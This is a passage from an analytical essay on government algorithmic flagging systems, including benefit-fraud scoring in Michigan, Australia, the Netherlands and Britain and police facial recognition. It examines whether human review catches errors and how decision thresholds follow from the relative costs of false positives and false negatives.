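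Blaming the algorithm is more plausible where a computer made the finding itself, as in Michigan, or where a model chose the suspects, as in the Netherlands. One test is whether a more accurate flag would have prevented the harm under the same procedure. In Britain, HMRC had already run a pilot close to this test. Its flags were more accurate, but 39 per cent of the people it suspended were still eligible. HMRC took the high share of ineligible claims as support for immediate suspension, and then used the same procedure on many more families.

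In Michigan, more accurate wage data would have prevented many wrong findings, but the agency would still have treated honest mistakes as fraud. In Australia, no calculation could have produced a person's fortnightly pay from one annual total, so the department needed payslips or employers' records. In the Netherlands, a more accurate model would have found more parents with faults in their paperwork, but the law would still have allowed officials to reclaim all of their benefits.

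The Dutch model itself also did harm, because it directed suspicion at particular groups and nobody could explain its choices to the parents. A fairer rule for recovering benefits would have made each wrong flag much less harmful, but the selection would still have been unfair.

Automation also let agencies apply bad procedures to many more people. Law Society Journal notes that the Australian department had used averaging before Robodebt, and that the main legal objection was to using an average as the only basis for a debt. Services Australia's list of the scheme's early versions includes a "manual intervention" programme. Before Robodebt, staff had reviewed about 20,000 mismatches for each year, according to extracts reprinted by Self-Employed Australia. Investigators' time had limited how many people the department could pursue, and automation largely removed that limit. In Michigan,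 where the agency had dismissed most of its investigators, Gilman reports that it went from collecting $3 million a year in penalties to $69 million.

Policy and law are therefore mostly to blame in all four cases, while automation helps explain how many people were harmed. This also makes it easier to hold somebody responsible, because officials chose to treat averages as proof, move the payroll check and suspend payments first. They could have chosen differently without changing any software.

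### Changes that would have prevented the harm

| Case | What produced the flag | Wrongly accused | Change that would have prevented most of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Fixed rules | About 44,000 fraud findings, later reversed | Making no fraud finding without reaching the claimant and finding evidence of intent |
| Australia | An averaging formula | Up to 433,000 people | Obtaining actual fortnightly pay before claiming a debt |
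| Netherlands | A learned risk model, and investigations of whole agencies | About 26,000 to 30,000 parents | Reclaiming only the part of the benefit that a parent could not justify |
| Britain | Matching against travel records | About 14,000 claimants | Waiting for a reply before stopping payments |

Restoring Britain's payroll check would not have been enough by itself, because it cleared only 5,327 (38 per cent) of the 14,156 people whose payments were wrongly suspended and could not help the self-employed, who are not in the payroll system. If HMRC had also waited for a reply, it would have protected anyone else who could show within a month that they lived in Britain. To protect people who missed the letter, HMRC would have needed to phone or text them before stopping their payments.

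Appeals help only if people know about the decision in time. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the Australian benefits agency generally should not start or continue collecting a debt while someone is disputing it. Pausing collection would have helped the people in Michigan's $55 million settlement, who had to repay before their appeals were over. But according to Gilman, most people accused through MiDAS learned of the finding only after their 30 days to appeal had passed. They needed a letter that reached them and explained the evidence, and an agency that did not find them guilty because they hadn't replied.

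In the British case, waiting another month before suspending payments would have cost little compared with the expected savings. Authorities often defend quick suspension because money is hard to recover once paid. Child benefit is £27.05 a week for the first child and £17.90 for each further child in 2026–27, and claimants have 1.7 children on average, so a typical family receives about £170 a month. Paying the 9,010 ineligible claimants for one more month would therefore have cost about £1.5 million, while HMRC expects to save £60 million from the first rollout. Each month of suspension would have withheld about £2.4 million from the 14,156 claimants who were eligible or whom HMRC later cleared.

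## Do human reviewers catch the errors?

When critics object that software casts suspicion on innocent people, authorities usually reply that a person makes the final decision. New York's police department (NYPD) says it does not arrest anyone solely because of a face match, according to Particle News' *City watchdog urged to probe NYPD facial recognition after wrongful arrest*. A UK Parliament committee document describes a similar process for live facial recognition cameras in Britain, in which an officer decides whether an alert is reasonable, then whether to approach the person, and then what else to do. Human review is a reassuring safeguard only if reviewers can tell correct flags from wrong ones.

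### What a second look does to precision

In the example of 100,000 claims, the model flags 1,200 wrong claims and 2,940 correct ones. Suppose a caseworker reviews every flag and confirms that 90 per cent of the wrong claims are wrong. How much she helps depends on how many of the correct claims she also judges to be wrong.

| Share of correct claims she confirms | Wrong claims confirmed | Correct claims confirmed | Precision after review |
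|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,080 | 294 | 79% |
| 50% | 1,080 | 1,470 | 42% |
| 90% | 1,080 | 2,646 | 29% |

In the bottom row, the caseworker dismisses wrong and correct claims at the same rate, so precision stays at 29 per cent. Her manager could still believe the check is working because she closes 414 files.

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly her confirmation indicates that a claim is wrong. It is the chance that she confirms a wrong claim divided by the chance that she confirms a correct one, so it is 9 in the top row (90 ÷ 10), 1.8 in the middle and 1 at the bottom. Multiplying the odds before review that a flagged claim is wrong by this ratio gives the odds once she has confirmed it. The odds before review are 1,200 to 2,940, or about 0.41 to 1. A ratio of 9 raises them to 3.7 to 1, a probability of 79 per cent, and a ratio of 1.8 raises them only to 0.73 to 1, or 42 per cent.

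The 10 per cent in the top row must be the caseworker's error rate on flagged claims, which are harder to judge than ordinary ones. The model has already cleared 97 in 100 correct claims, and the rest look most like wrong claims on paper. Our shift worker's claim is among them because her employer paid two months' wages together. A caseworker who opens the same payroll report will see the same mismatch and may well draw the same conclusion, but one who phones the employer will get information that the model didn't have. Review improves precision to the extent that it adds such information, so having a second caseworker read the same file helps little.

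### Comparing faces that software chose for their likeness

Face searches are an extreme case. In the earlier hypothetical search of 19 million custody images, the software returned about 19 strangers and, half the time, the right man. Each stranger was returned because he looks more like the man in the picture than almost anyone else in the database. An operator who compares the faces is repeating the software's test on the people she is most likely to mistake for him.

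Suppose she accepts the right man 90 per cent of the time when he is on the list, and wrongly accepts 5 per cent of the lookalikes. An average search then produces 0.45 correct confirmations and 0.95 wrong ones, so about two in three of her confirmed matches are wrong. If she accepted only 1 per cent of the lookalikes, about three in ten would still be wrong.

Suppose the CCTV shows that the culprit is about 5 feet 6 inches tall, and only one in five of the lookalikes is near that height. Checking heights removes four-fifths of the wrong confirmations and, if the records are accurate, none of the right ones. This reduces wrong confirmations as much as cutting the operator's error rate from 5 per cent to 1 per cent would, and it is much easier.

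### What experiments have found

The best-known test of how well people check a face-recognition system's results is *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015), which used a system that screened Australian passport applications for identity fraud. Participants saw a photograph beside a list of similar faces that the software had picked from a large passport database, and had to say whether the same person was on the list. They got more than half of the adult faces wrong, counting both missed matches and wrong choices. Passport officers who used the system every day did no better than students, while specialist examiners with long training were 20 percentage points more accurate. Software has improved greatly since then, so the error rates are out of date. The finding that daily practice didn't help is probably more durable, since officers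 can't learn much from their mistakes if they seldom find out about them.

Knowing an earlier decision also affects reviewers. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, asked 376 volunteers to rate how alike pairs of faces were. Some pairs carried a label of "same" or "different", presented as the earlier decision of a computer or a person. The labels did not change how well volunteers told matching pairs from non-matching ones, but a label of "same" made them more likely to call a pair a match, whether or not it was one. This is a form of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking, although labels attributed to a person had as much influence. A colleague who sees the first operator's verdict before countersigning a match is open to the same influence.

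Evidence from child welfare is more encouraging. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff answer calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide whether to open an investigation. A model gives each case a score from 1 to 20 based on administrative records. For a time, a technical fault fed some wrong inputs into the model, so some scores were too high or too low. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compares the scores staff saw with recalculated ones. Staff were less likely to follow the model when the score they saw was wrong, even where they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

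The staff didn't know about the fault, but they had heard the caller's allegation, which the model did not use, and they could look up the family's history themselves. The study has two limits. The fault was an accident, so cases with wrong scores may have differed from the rest in other ways. A score also counted as wrong only if it differed from what the model should have produced, and even the correct score could have been a poor guide to whether a child was in danger.

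By contrast, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, found that reviewers didn't recognise bad advice. The 1,400 banking and personnel professionals, from Italy and Germany, made lending or hiring decisions with AI recommendations and were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to override the system. The result understandably differs from Allegheny's, because a discriminatory pattern shows up across many applications and may be invisible in any one of them, whereas a hotline worker can notice that a single score doesn't fit what she has just heard.

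Ben Green, who researches algorithms and public policy, thinks governments rely on human review far too readily. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and argued that most people cannot provide the oversight they require. He argued that the policies also cause harm, because an agency can defend a faulty tool by pointing to the person who checks it, and that person takes the blame when the tool fails. Green would require an agency to show evidence that its form of oversight works before it uses the tool.

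The example of Allegheny's staff suggests that Green is too pessimistic about some jobs. But it still seems right to make an agency prove that its reviewers catch errors, because the agency can run the test and the people it accuses cannot. An agency that trusts its reviewers without that proof may also accept a weaker model or a lower threshold than it otherwise would.

### Police in Britain

British police have relied on human checks to contain the bias that official testing found in the algorithm behind the national database search. The *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS DBScan ID v55* reports that police are confident their training and working practices protect the public from the bias, but ministers asked the police inspectorate to look into the matter.

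The inspectors' November 2026 report only weakly supports that confidence. Inspectors found that some investigators did not know a match is only intelligence, and that some didn't always make enough further enquiries before acting on one. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) quotes their finding that in a small number of cases officers relied too heavily on results, "which led to inappropriate investigative action". Some users had uploaded blurred pictures or pictures with several faces, which make the software's list less reliable and give the operator less to compare.

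The inspectors did not publish an error rate for the reviewers, and it would be hard to calculate one. Police do not always log their use of the searches, as CaraComp notes, so a person can become a suspect without any record of why. Pete Fussey, a professor who has advised police on the technology, said the law requires meaningful human scrutiny, but the report has examples of investigators taking the computer's suggestions at face value. The information regulator's audits of police forces had similar results. Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* lists training, record-keeping and staff's understanding of their roles among the things forces needed to improve.

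When few facial searches succeed, even a small error rate among the people who check the results matters a great deal. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* counts 81 positive matches or leads from 4,006 searches, or about 2 per cent. In England and Wales, 74 per cent of searches returned at least one possible match, but that appears to count what the software returned, while the Scottish figure counts results that proved useful. On the Scottish figures, most of a reviewer's work is rejecting lookalikes. If reviewers wrongly confirmed somebody in only 1 in 100 of the searches that should have led nowhere, they would produce about 40 wrong matches, half of the Scottish total. The review offers no evidence that they did.

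### Missing reviews in New York

The NYPD's written rules are stricter. A second member of the team must look at each match, and a supervisor must approve it before it goes to detectives. The policy also calls a match "solely an investigative lead and not probable cause for arrest".

On 17 November 2026 the city's Department of Investigation reported that the force often skipped the supervisor's review. CaraComp's *Biometrics* (2026) puts the number of unreviewed searches at about 8,700, a third of roughly 26,000 in 2025. That figure is doubtful because the article attributes the 26,000 searches to one unit, the Facial Identification Section, and the skipped reviews to another, the Intelligence Division. A third of the Intelligence Division's own searches could be far fewer than 8,700. CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Systems* (2026) instead attributes all 26,000 searches to the Intelligence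 Division. Both give the unreviewed share as a third.

Investigators also broke the rules by searching with photographs of well-known people as stand-ins for a suspect. A reviewer could compare the stand-in with the software's results perfectly and still learn almost nothing about the suspect, because the search didn't use the suspect's face.

Another rule limits which photographs police may search. The Legal Aid Society (2025), which defends people who can't afford a lawyer, quotes a policy that bans comparisons with images outside the NYPD's own collection unless one of three senior officials approves them for a stated reason. Legal Aid alleges that a unit in the Intelligence Division bypassed this safeguard by avoiding the required paperwork and getting other agencies, including the fire department, to run searches.

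### How many wrongful arrests have there been?

Nobody keeps an official U.S. count of wrongful arrests after face matches, and the available totals cover different places and periods. The Innocence Project counts at least seven confirmed misidentifications, six of them of Black people. The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) found at least eight wrongful arrests and concluded that police could have ruled out most of the suspects through basic work such as checking alibis. Legal Aid says it has seen seven cases in New York alone over five years, according to The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report*. CaraComp reports that a Tennessee woman spent 108 days in jail after a face match in Fargo, North Dakota.

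The Post's eight cases were all outside New York, so adding Legal Aid's seven and the Tennessee woman's gives about 16. The real number is probably higher, because a defendant may never learn that police used the software. Calculating an error rate from any of these counts would require knowing how many arrests followed a match.

In April 2025, New York police arrested Trevis Williams, one of Legal Aid's seven, for indecent exposure. The man they wanted was 5 feet 6 inches tall, and Williams is 6 feet 2. Police held him for two days. His lawyer says prosecutors continued with the case after the defence gave them evidence that he had been nowhere near the scene. They dropped the charges in July, after phone data indicated he was elsewhere. Police could have noticed the height difference before the arrest, and it should have outweighed any facial likeness.

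### Four approvals from one blurred picture

Robert Williams was the first American publicly known to have been wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition match. In October 2018 a man stole five watches from a shop in Detroit, and a security camera recorded a dim, grainy picture of the thief in a cap. Michigan's state police used software to compare that picture with a database of photographs. The software listed 243 possible matches, and the photograph from Williams's expired driving licence was ninth. The table lists what happened next, according to Williams's lawsuit and press reports.

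| Who approved the match | What they had to go on |
|---|---|
| State police analyst, who picked Williams from the list | The blurred picture and the software's results |
| Security contractor, who picked him from six photographs | The same camera's footage, as she had not been in the shop during the theft |
| Detroit detective, who asked for a warrant | The analyst's report and the contractor's choice |
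| Prosecutor and magistrate, who approved it | The detective's request |

The case looked stronger at each step, but none of these people had learned anything that linked Williams to the shop. The photo lineup did the most damage, because it looked like an eyewitness identification. The software had listed Williams because he resembled the man in the picture, and the other five people in the lineup had not been picked by a search for lookalikes, so someone who had watched the footage would be likely to choose him.

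The analyst's report carried a warning in capital letters that it was not a positive identification and not grounds for arrest. The detective may have thought he was heeding it, since he also had the lineup. In January 2020 police arrested Williams outside his home in front of his wife and young daughters and held him for about 30 hours. When detectives showed him the picture from the shop, he held it beside his face to show that it was someone else. He later found a video he had posted from his car around the time of the theft.

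Detroit settled his lawsuit in June 2024 for $300,000 and new rules that a federal court can enforce for four years. Police may not arrest someone based only on a face match, or only on a match followed by a photo lineup. Before putting someone the software suggested in a lineup, they need independent and reliable evidence linking that person to the crime. Officers must be trained on the technology's risks, including its higher error rates for people of colour. The department also agreed to review cases since 2017 in which it used facial recognition to obtain an arrest warrant.

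The lineup rule is the most valuable of these because it addresses the step that the older warnings missed. It will also prevent some correct identifications when the police have only a picture of the culprit. That loss seems worth accepting, because a witness who is shown a lookalike can't tell the police that they have the wrong person.

### When review has worked

Review has worked best when reviewers could quickly find out something new. Metropolitan Police officers dismissed four of their ten false live-camera alerts at a glance and resolved the other six with a brief conversation. The British tax authority's payroll check was similarly useful for child benefit, as long as staff made it before stopping payments.

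Investigators do worse when they read the same evidence as the computer. Michigan reversed 44 per cent of the fraud findings its investigators had handled. Many of these findings rested on averaged wages, which investigators could not have corrected however carefully they read the evidence.

Reviewers also need permission to disagree with the predictions. The Allegheny staff needed a supervisor's approval to depart from the highest scores, but they still did so more often when the scores were wrong. An office encourages caseworkers to confirm flags if they must justify every flag they dismiss but none that they confirm. Targets for files closed per day have a similar effect, because accepting the computer's prediction is usually quicker than phoning an employer to check it.

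An agency can find out how good its reviewers are by giving them cases whose answers it already knows. The best test cases are old claims that the model flagged and a full investigation cleared, since these are the kind that fool people. If the agency slips 100 of them into a caseworker's files and she confirms 10, her true rate of wrongly confirming such claims is probably between 4 and 16 per cent. If she also confirms 90 per cent of the claims that really are wrong, precision after her review would be between about 70 and 90 per cent. With 400 test cases and the same 10 per cent rate, the range for precision would narrow to between 74 and 84 per cent.

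Hiding the score until the caseworker has written down her own view would also help, but it isn't enough if she knows that the model flagged every file on her desk. The office can solve this by mixing in randomly chosen files, which it needs anyway to estimate how many cases it misses, without telling her which are which.

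## What threshold follows from the costs of the two errors?

Even after a careful review, an office can usually only estimate the probability that a claim is wrong. The probability it should require before acting depends on how much harm acting would do if the claimant is honest, compared with the harm of leaving a wrong claim alone.

Call the probability *p*, the harm of a false positive C_FP and the harm of a false negative C_FN. If the office acts, the claimant is honest with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected harm is (1 − *p*) × C_FP. If it does nothing, the expected harm is *p* × C_FN. Acting is at least as good as doing nothing when

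(1 − *p*) × C_FP ≤ *p* × C_FN

which rearranges to

*p* ≥ C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

If the two errors are equally harmful, the threshold is 50 per cent. If a false positive does five times as much harm as a false negative, the threshold is 5 ÷ 6, or 83 per cent. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the harm from a false positive to the harm from a false negative, so doubling both harms doesn't change it. The rule is simpler in odds, where the agency acts if the odds that the claim is wrong are at least that ratio.

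The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* traces this way of thinking about proof in court to two American articles from 1968 and 1969. Doctors use the same reasoning. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (Dominitz and Manski, 2026) cites an American guideline that suggests considering preventive drugs for women whose predicted five-year risk of invasive breast cancer is above 1.66 per cent. Such a low threshold makes sense if the drugs do far less harm than an untreated cancer.

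### Pricing all four outcomes

Correct decisions can cost something too. A letter takes up staff time whether or not the claim is wrong. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives a general rule that includes the costs of all four outcomes. It replaces C_FP with the extra cost of acting when the claim is correct, and C_FN with the extra cost of not acting when it is wrong. The table gives invented costs for the four outcomes when the action is a letter asking for payslips.

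| | Claim is correct | Claim is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Send the letter | £50 | £50 |
| Do nothing | £0 | £300 |

A letter costs £50 in the caseworker's and claimant's time, and prevents a £300 overpayment if the claim is wrong. Writing to an honest claimant therefore costs £50 unnecessarily, and ignoring a wrong claim costs £250, which is the £300 overpayment minus the £50 saved by not writing. The threshold is 50 ÷ (50 + 250), or about 17 per cent.

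Elkan's rule applies only if each mistake costs more than the corresponding correct decision. If a letter cost £400, the office would lose money by sending one even when the claim was wrong, so it should never send one, whatever the score.

He also warns against measuring costs from different starting points. Suppose the office counts the £300 as a loss when it misses a wrong claim and again as a gain when it catches one. Catching the claim then seems worth £550 instead of £250, because the office has counted the same £300 twice. The threshold falls to 8 per cent, and the office would write to many more honest people.

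The costs can also differ from case to case. In Elkan's example of credit card fraud, a bank loses the whole amount if it approves a fraudulent purchase, earns 2 per cent on a genuine one, loses $20 in goodwill if it refuses a genuine one, and gains $20 if it refuses a fraudulent one. On these figures the bank should refuse a $50 purchase if the chance of fraud is above 23 per cent, but a $1,000 purchase if it is above 4 per cent. A benefit office could ask for payslips at a lower score when the award is large. It shouldn't automatically lower the score for stopping payments too, because an honest claimant with a large award also loses more.

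### Different actions need different thresholds

| Action | Harm if the person is innocent | Harm of not acting if the person is guilty | Cost ratio | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for documents | £50 | £250 | 0.2 | 17% |
| Stop payments for a month while waiting for a reply | £3,000 | £600 | 5 | 83% |
| Arrest | 10 units | 1 unit | 10 | 91% |

The second row compares stopping payments with the next mildest option, writing to the claimant while continuing to pay. Waiting costs the office at most one more month's rent, here £600. Losing that rent does an honest claimant £3,000 of harm on average, because a few such claimants lose their homes. If the office compared suspension with doing nothing, it would count savings that a letter could achieve as benefits of suspension.

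Our shift worker's score of 0.17 is just high enough, if it is well calibrated, for the office to ask for her payslips, but far too low for it to stop paying her rent. An office that used a single threshold for both actions would either stop paying the rent of people who are probably honest or wait until it was 83 per cent sure before asking for payslips.

Suppose she doesn't reply. If 1 in 5 people with correct claims ignore official letters and 3 in 5 people with wrong claims do, silence is three times as common among wrong claims. Her silence therefore raises the odds that her claim is wrong from about 0.2 to 0.6. That is a probability of 38 per cent, still less than half the threshold for stopping payments. To reach the threshold, the office would need further evidence that is about eight times as common among wrong claims as among correct ones, such as an employer's record of pay she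 never declared. Kaplow (2024) argues that these ratios, called likelihood ratios, could clarify many legal standards, although legal writers have mostly discussed them in connection with scientific evidence such as DNA.

### Blackstone's ten guilty persons

The cost ratio of 10 for an arrest comes from the eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone, who wrote that "it is better that ten guilty persons escape, than that one innocent suffer". Nobody calculated this number. *n Guilty Men* (Volokh, 1997), a history of the ratios that writers have proposed, opens with Abraham asking God to spare Sodom if it had fifty righteous people.

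If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the threshold for conviction should be a 91 per cent probability of guilt. *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* (1996) shows that this threshold doesn't guarantee ten wrongful acquittals for each wrongful conviction, though many people take Blackstone to mean both that the errors should be weighted this way and that a good system should produce them in this ratio. The ratio also depends on how many of the people judged are guilty and how well the evidence separates them from the innocent.

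Suppose an authority acts against everyone whose probability of guilt is at least 91 per cent, and its probabilities are accurate.

| People judged | False positives | Missed offenders | Missed offenders per false positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people at 95% | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, plus 1,000 people at 50% | 50 | 500 | 10 |
| The same 1,000 at 95%, plus 1,000 people at 5% | 50 | 50 | 1 |

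The authority treats the first 1,000 people identically in every row. The ratio changes from 0 to 10 or to 1 only because the pile also includes files on other people, and the authority acts against none of them.

An authority that tried to bring the ratio in the bottom row to 10 would have to let off about 310 of the people scored at 95 per cent. It would free about 295 offenders to spare 15 or 16 innocent people, or 19 offenders for each innocent person. If it believed that one false accusation was as bad as ten missed offenders, this would make things worse by its own standard. Blackstone's number can therefore express the relative harm of the two errors, but it should not be used as a target for the ratio of their counts.

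A fixed ratio between the two errors does not apply to every decision. Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, imagines doctors deciding that it is better for ten sick patients to go untreated than for one healthy patient to have surgery. He calls such formulas absurd because the right threshold depends on what the disease and the operation do to people. Likewise, the right threshold for sending a tax letter or making an arrest depends on what that action does to people.

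### Limited staff, and counting people instead of rates

Limited staff can raise the threshold. If the office doesn't have time to send every letter that the costs justify, it should write to the people for whom a letter does the most good, who are not always those with the highest scores. A letter with a 30 per cent chance of preventing a £250 loss and a 70 per cent chance of wasting £50 is worth £40 on average. A letter with a 20 per cent chance of preventing a £1,000 loss and an 80 per cent chance of wasting £50 is worth £160, so the office should send that one first.

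An office should also be careful about minimising error rates instead of harm to people. Singh and colleagues apply weights to the rates of the two kinds of error. An official might choose equal weights because they look neutral, without realising that she was treating a missed wrong claim as far worse than a wrongly flagged claimant. In the example of 100,000 claims, one percentage point of the false negative rate is 20 people and one point of the false positive rate is 980. Equal weights would therefore treat one missed wrong claim as equal to 49 wrongly flagged claimants, and would put the threshold at 2 per cent if gaps between groups had no weight.

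### When the score is wrong or uncertain

The formula works only with accurate probabilities. In the earlier calibration table, 1,000 people had scores averaging 90 per cent, but only 600 of them were true cases. An office that treated these scores as accurate probabilities would stop all 1,000 people's payments. With the amounts above, it would save £360,000 (600 × £600) and do £1.2 million of harm to innocent people (400 × £3,000).

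Elkan's remedy is to find by experiment the score that corresponds to the required probability. LMU's *Empirical Thresholding*, a set of university teaching slides, describes a more direct method, which is to try different thresholds on data the model hasn't seen, add up the costs of the errors at each one, and choose the threshold with the lowest total. In its bank loan example, the formula gives a threshold of 75 per cent, but the threshold with the lowest total cost for one popular type of model was substantially different. This method requires knowing the truth about people on both sides of the threshold, so an agency that investigates only the people it flags would also have to check a random sample of the others.

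The marginal hit rate, the share of true cases among people who only just reach the threshold, should match the cost-based figure, because average precision can hide poor decisions about these people. Suppose an office stops payments for 600 people, of whom 95 per cent are true cases, and for 200 lower-scoring people, of whom 50 per cent are. Its overall precision is 84 per cent, above the cost-based threshold of 83 per cent. But among the 200 lower-scoring people, stopping payments saves £600 in each of 100 true cases and does £3,000 of harm in each of 100 false ones.

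Sometimes the office can only narrow the probability to a range. Dominitz and Manski judge decisions by their regret, which is how much worse the result is than it would have been if the decision-maker had known the true probability. A cautious office can choose the action whose largest possible regret over that range is smaller.

Suppose the chance that a claim is wrong is somewhere between 60 and 95 per cent, and the office is considering stopping payments. If it stops them and the true chance is 60 per cent, that is 23.3 percentage points below the threshold of 83.3 per cent. Each point costs £36, because the two harms add up to £3,600, so the regret is £840. If it keeps paying and the true chance is 95 per cent, the regret is 11.7 × £36, or about £420. The office should keep paying, because the largest possible regret is smaller. With these costs, the rule is to stop payments only if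 the middle of the range is above the threshold.

This also helps when equally good models disagree. Two models mentioned earlier put the same person's risk at 9.3 and 40.0 per cent. The midpoint is about 25 per cent, which is high enough to justify a letter. Neither estimate is high enough to justify stopping payments, so the disagreement doesn't affect that decision.

Dominitz and Manski show that if a model has the wrong form, such as a straight line fitted to a risk that rises and falls, its regret can remain large however much data analysts collect. The best threshold for a correct model may then be a poor one for this model. In their calculations with four types of person, regret was often close to zero when they assumed that risk never fell from one type to the next and chose the threshold to suit the model. They name policing and fraud detection among the uses, but their calculations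 are theoretical, and they didn't test an agency's system.

### Capping the share of innocent people flagged

Officials who do not want to put a number on the harm of missing an offender could instead set a maximum false positive rate and catch as many offenders as they can without exceeding it. Statisticians call this the Neyman-Pearson approach. It lets officials make the public a promise that is easy to understand, for example that no more than 1 in 1,000 honest claimants will lose their payments by mistake.

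A cap on the false positive rate does not account for how common offences are. In the earlier table of base rates, precision ranged from 83 per cent down to 2 per cent at the same false positive rate of 3 per cent. The agency could therefore stay within the cap while having almost no grounds for acting against the people it flags.

Dominitz and Manski object more generally to Neyman-Pearson tests. They agree with the statistician Abraham Wald, who proposed in 1939 to replace these tests with a theory that weighs the consequences of each decision. Their argument seems sound for choosing an ordinary threshold. A cap is still useful as a second limit, because officials may underestimate the harm of false positives. An agency could calculate one threshold from costs and another from the cap, and use the higher.

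### Choosing the threshold for its effect on behaviour

So far we have treated the number of offenders as fixed. But people who expect to escape punishment may be more likely to cheat, and honest people who expect to be punished anyway have less reason to stay honest. In 1986 the economist Ivan Png included both errors in the theory of deterrence. *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence* (Rizzolli and Stanca, 2012) gives a simple version of his result.

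Suppose the penalty for a false claim is £1,000, and the agency penalises 60 per cent of cheats and 3 per cent of honest claimants. The expected penalty is then £600 for a cheat and £30 for an honest claimant, so cheating costs only £570 more than honesty. That difference falls by £10 whether the agency penalises another 1 per cent of honest claimants or misses another 1 per cent of cheats, so the two errors weaken deterrence equally.

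If deterrence were all that mattered, the agency should make the gap between these two rates as wide as possible by lowering the threshold until the people at the margin were no more likely than average to have a wrong claim. With a base rate of 2 per cent, that means penalising anyone with more than a 2 per cent chance of guilt, although 49 in 50 of the people at the threshold would be innocent. Few people would accept such a system, which suggests that the harm to those wrongly punished should count in its own right. *Deterrence vs Judicial Error*, a paper on standards of proof, reaches a compatible conclusion in its model, where the best legal system has a more demanding standard when avoiding error matters more and incentives are not paramount.

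The two errors weaken deterrence equally only if people are also indifferent to risk. Rizzolli and Stanca show that if people dislike risk, wrongful punishment weakens deterrence more than wrongful acquittal. In two laboratory experiments, they let participants steal from each other under different chances of each error. Both errors increased stealing, and wrongful punishment increased it more. The difference disappeared when they adjusted the odds to keep the expected attraction of stealing the same, so they found no extra reaction to the injustice itself. However, the sums were small, and people may react differently to losing their rent money.

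Mistaken identity may be an exception. Rizzolli and Stanca mention an argument that wrongful convictions don't weaken deterrence when the crime is real and only the culprit is wrong. A face search might wrongly match a man to somebody else's robbery whether or not he commits one himself, so that risk gives him no extra reason to rob. A benefit score is different because a claimant who cheats no longer risks a false accusation, only the risk of being caught.

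Compensation can restore part of the reward for honesty. If the agency fully repaid honest claimants it had penalised, the £30 in the example would disappear. *State Liability for Wrongful Conviction* (Fon and Schäfer, 2007) finds that compensation can reduce crime for this reason, but warns that it may also distort how judges behave.

Png's comparison leaves out the loss when people give up lawful activities for fear of a false accusation. Kaplow includes it, and would lower the threshold only while the gain from preventing harmful acts exceeds the loss from discouraging harmless ones. In one of his illustrations, a slightly lower threshold raises the expected penalty from 100 to 110 for a harmful act and from 10 to 12 for a harmless one. Each harmful act prevented would have done 300 of harm to society but was worth about 105 to the person deterred, so preventing it gains about 195. Each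 harmless act given up is a loss of about 11. Lowering the threshold is therefore worthwhile unless it discourages more than about 18 harmless acts for every harmful act it prevents.

The loss is so small in Kaplow's calculation because he assumes that people know the risk and weigh it calmly, so only those with little to gain are put off. But an eligible tenant who has heard that the office stops paying people's rent may give up thousands of pounds because of a small risk. Kaplow acknowledges that the information his calculation requires is hard to get.

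He also argues that a higher threshold could increase the number of false accusations. If it deters fewer burglars, there will be more burglaries, more investigations and more innocent suspects. This could happen only if the loss of deterrence were large. If a higher threshold halved the share of investigations that led to a wrongful arrest, burglaries would have to more than double before the number of wrongful arrests rose.

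Deterrence therefore doesn't need a separate rule. An agency with good evidence that punishment prevents later fraud can add the fraud prevented to C_FN, and if it finds that wrongful suspensions scare eligible people away, it can add their losses to C_FP. Kaplow treats decisions about future conduct, such as granting a licence, as closer to choosing a medical treatment. Holding a payment during an inquiry is more like those decisions than a fine, so deterrence should usually count for less in deciding whether to hold one.

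### Is it wrong to calculate at all?

In 1971 the American constitutional lawyer Laurence Tribe objected to setting standards of proof by this kind of arithmetic. He accepted that any court will sometimes convict an innocent person by mistake, but thought it very different for a jury to convict someone while acknowledging, say, a 1 in 20 chance that he is innocent. He argued that the jury would be telling the accused that the court would rather risk punishing him wrongly than insist on better evidence. A community that openly chose how many innocent people to convict would also find it hard to keep saying that it never sacrifices them for the benefit of others.

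Tribe also objected that a wrongful conviction may be worse if the jury had serious doubts than if it was almost certain, so the costs in the formula depend on the probability of guilt. He thought this could mean that no single threshold exists. *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* argues that there is exactly one threshold between 0 and 1 if the costs change steadily with the probability. If doubt changes the costs of both errors by the same amount, the ordinary formula still gives that threshold.

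The moral objection is harder to answer. Pi, Parisi and Luppi (2020) point out that refusing to state a number also harms people. Studies of mock juries and judges have found that people understand "reasonable doubt" very differently, so one defendant may go to prison on the same evidence that gets another acquitted. Avoiding a number hides the risk to innocent people without removing it. This reply is especially strong for scoring systems, because software can't apply a threshold until someone has set one. The only question is whether the people affected can find out what the threshold is and why it was chosen.

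Tribe is still right that the authority can often look for more evidence, which the two-option formula leaves out. A 91 per cent chance of guilt may justify an arrest if the alternative is to let a dangerous man disappear, but not if an officer could check his alibi in ten minutes. Tribe's objection has a great deal of force against automatic penalties, but little against a letter asking for payslips, which accuses nobody.

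### Whose harm counts?

The threshold depends heavily on which harms the office includes. The table adds up the harms of wrongly stopping a month's payments, which total £3,000, and keeps the cost of a missed case at £600. All the amounts are invented.

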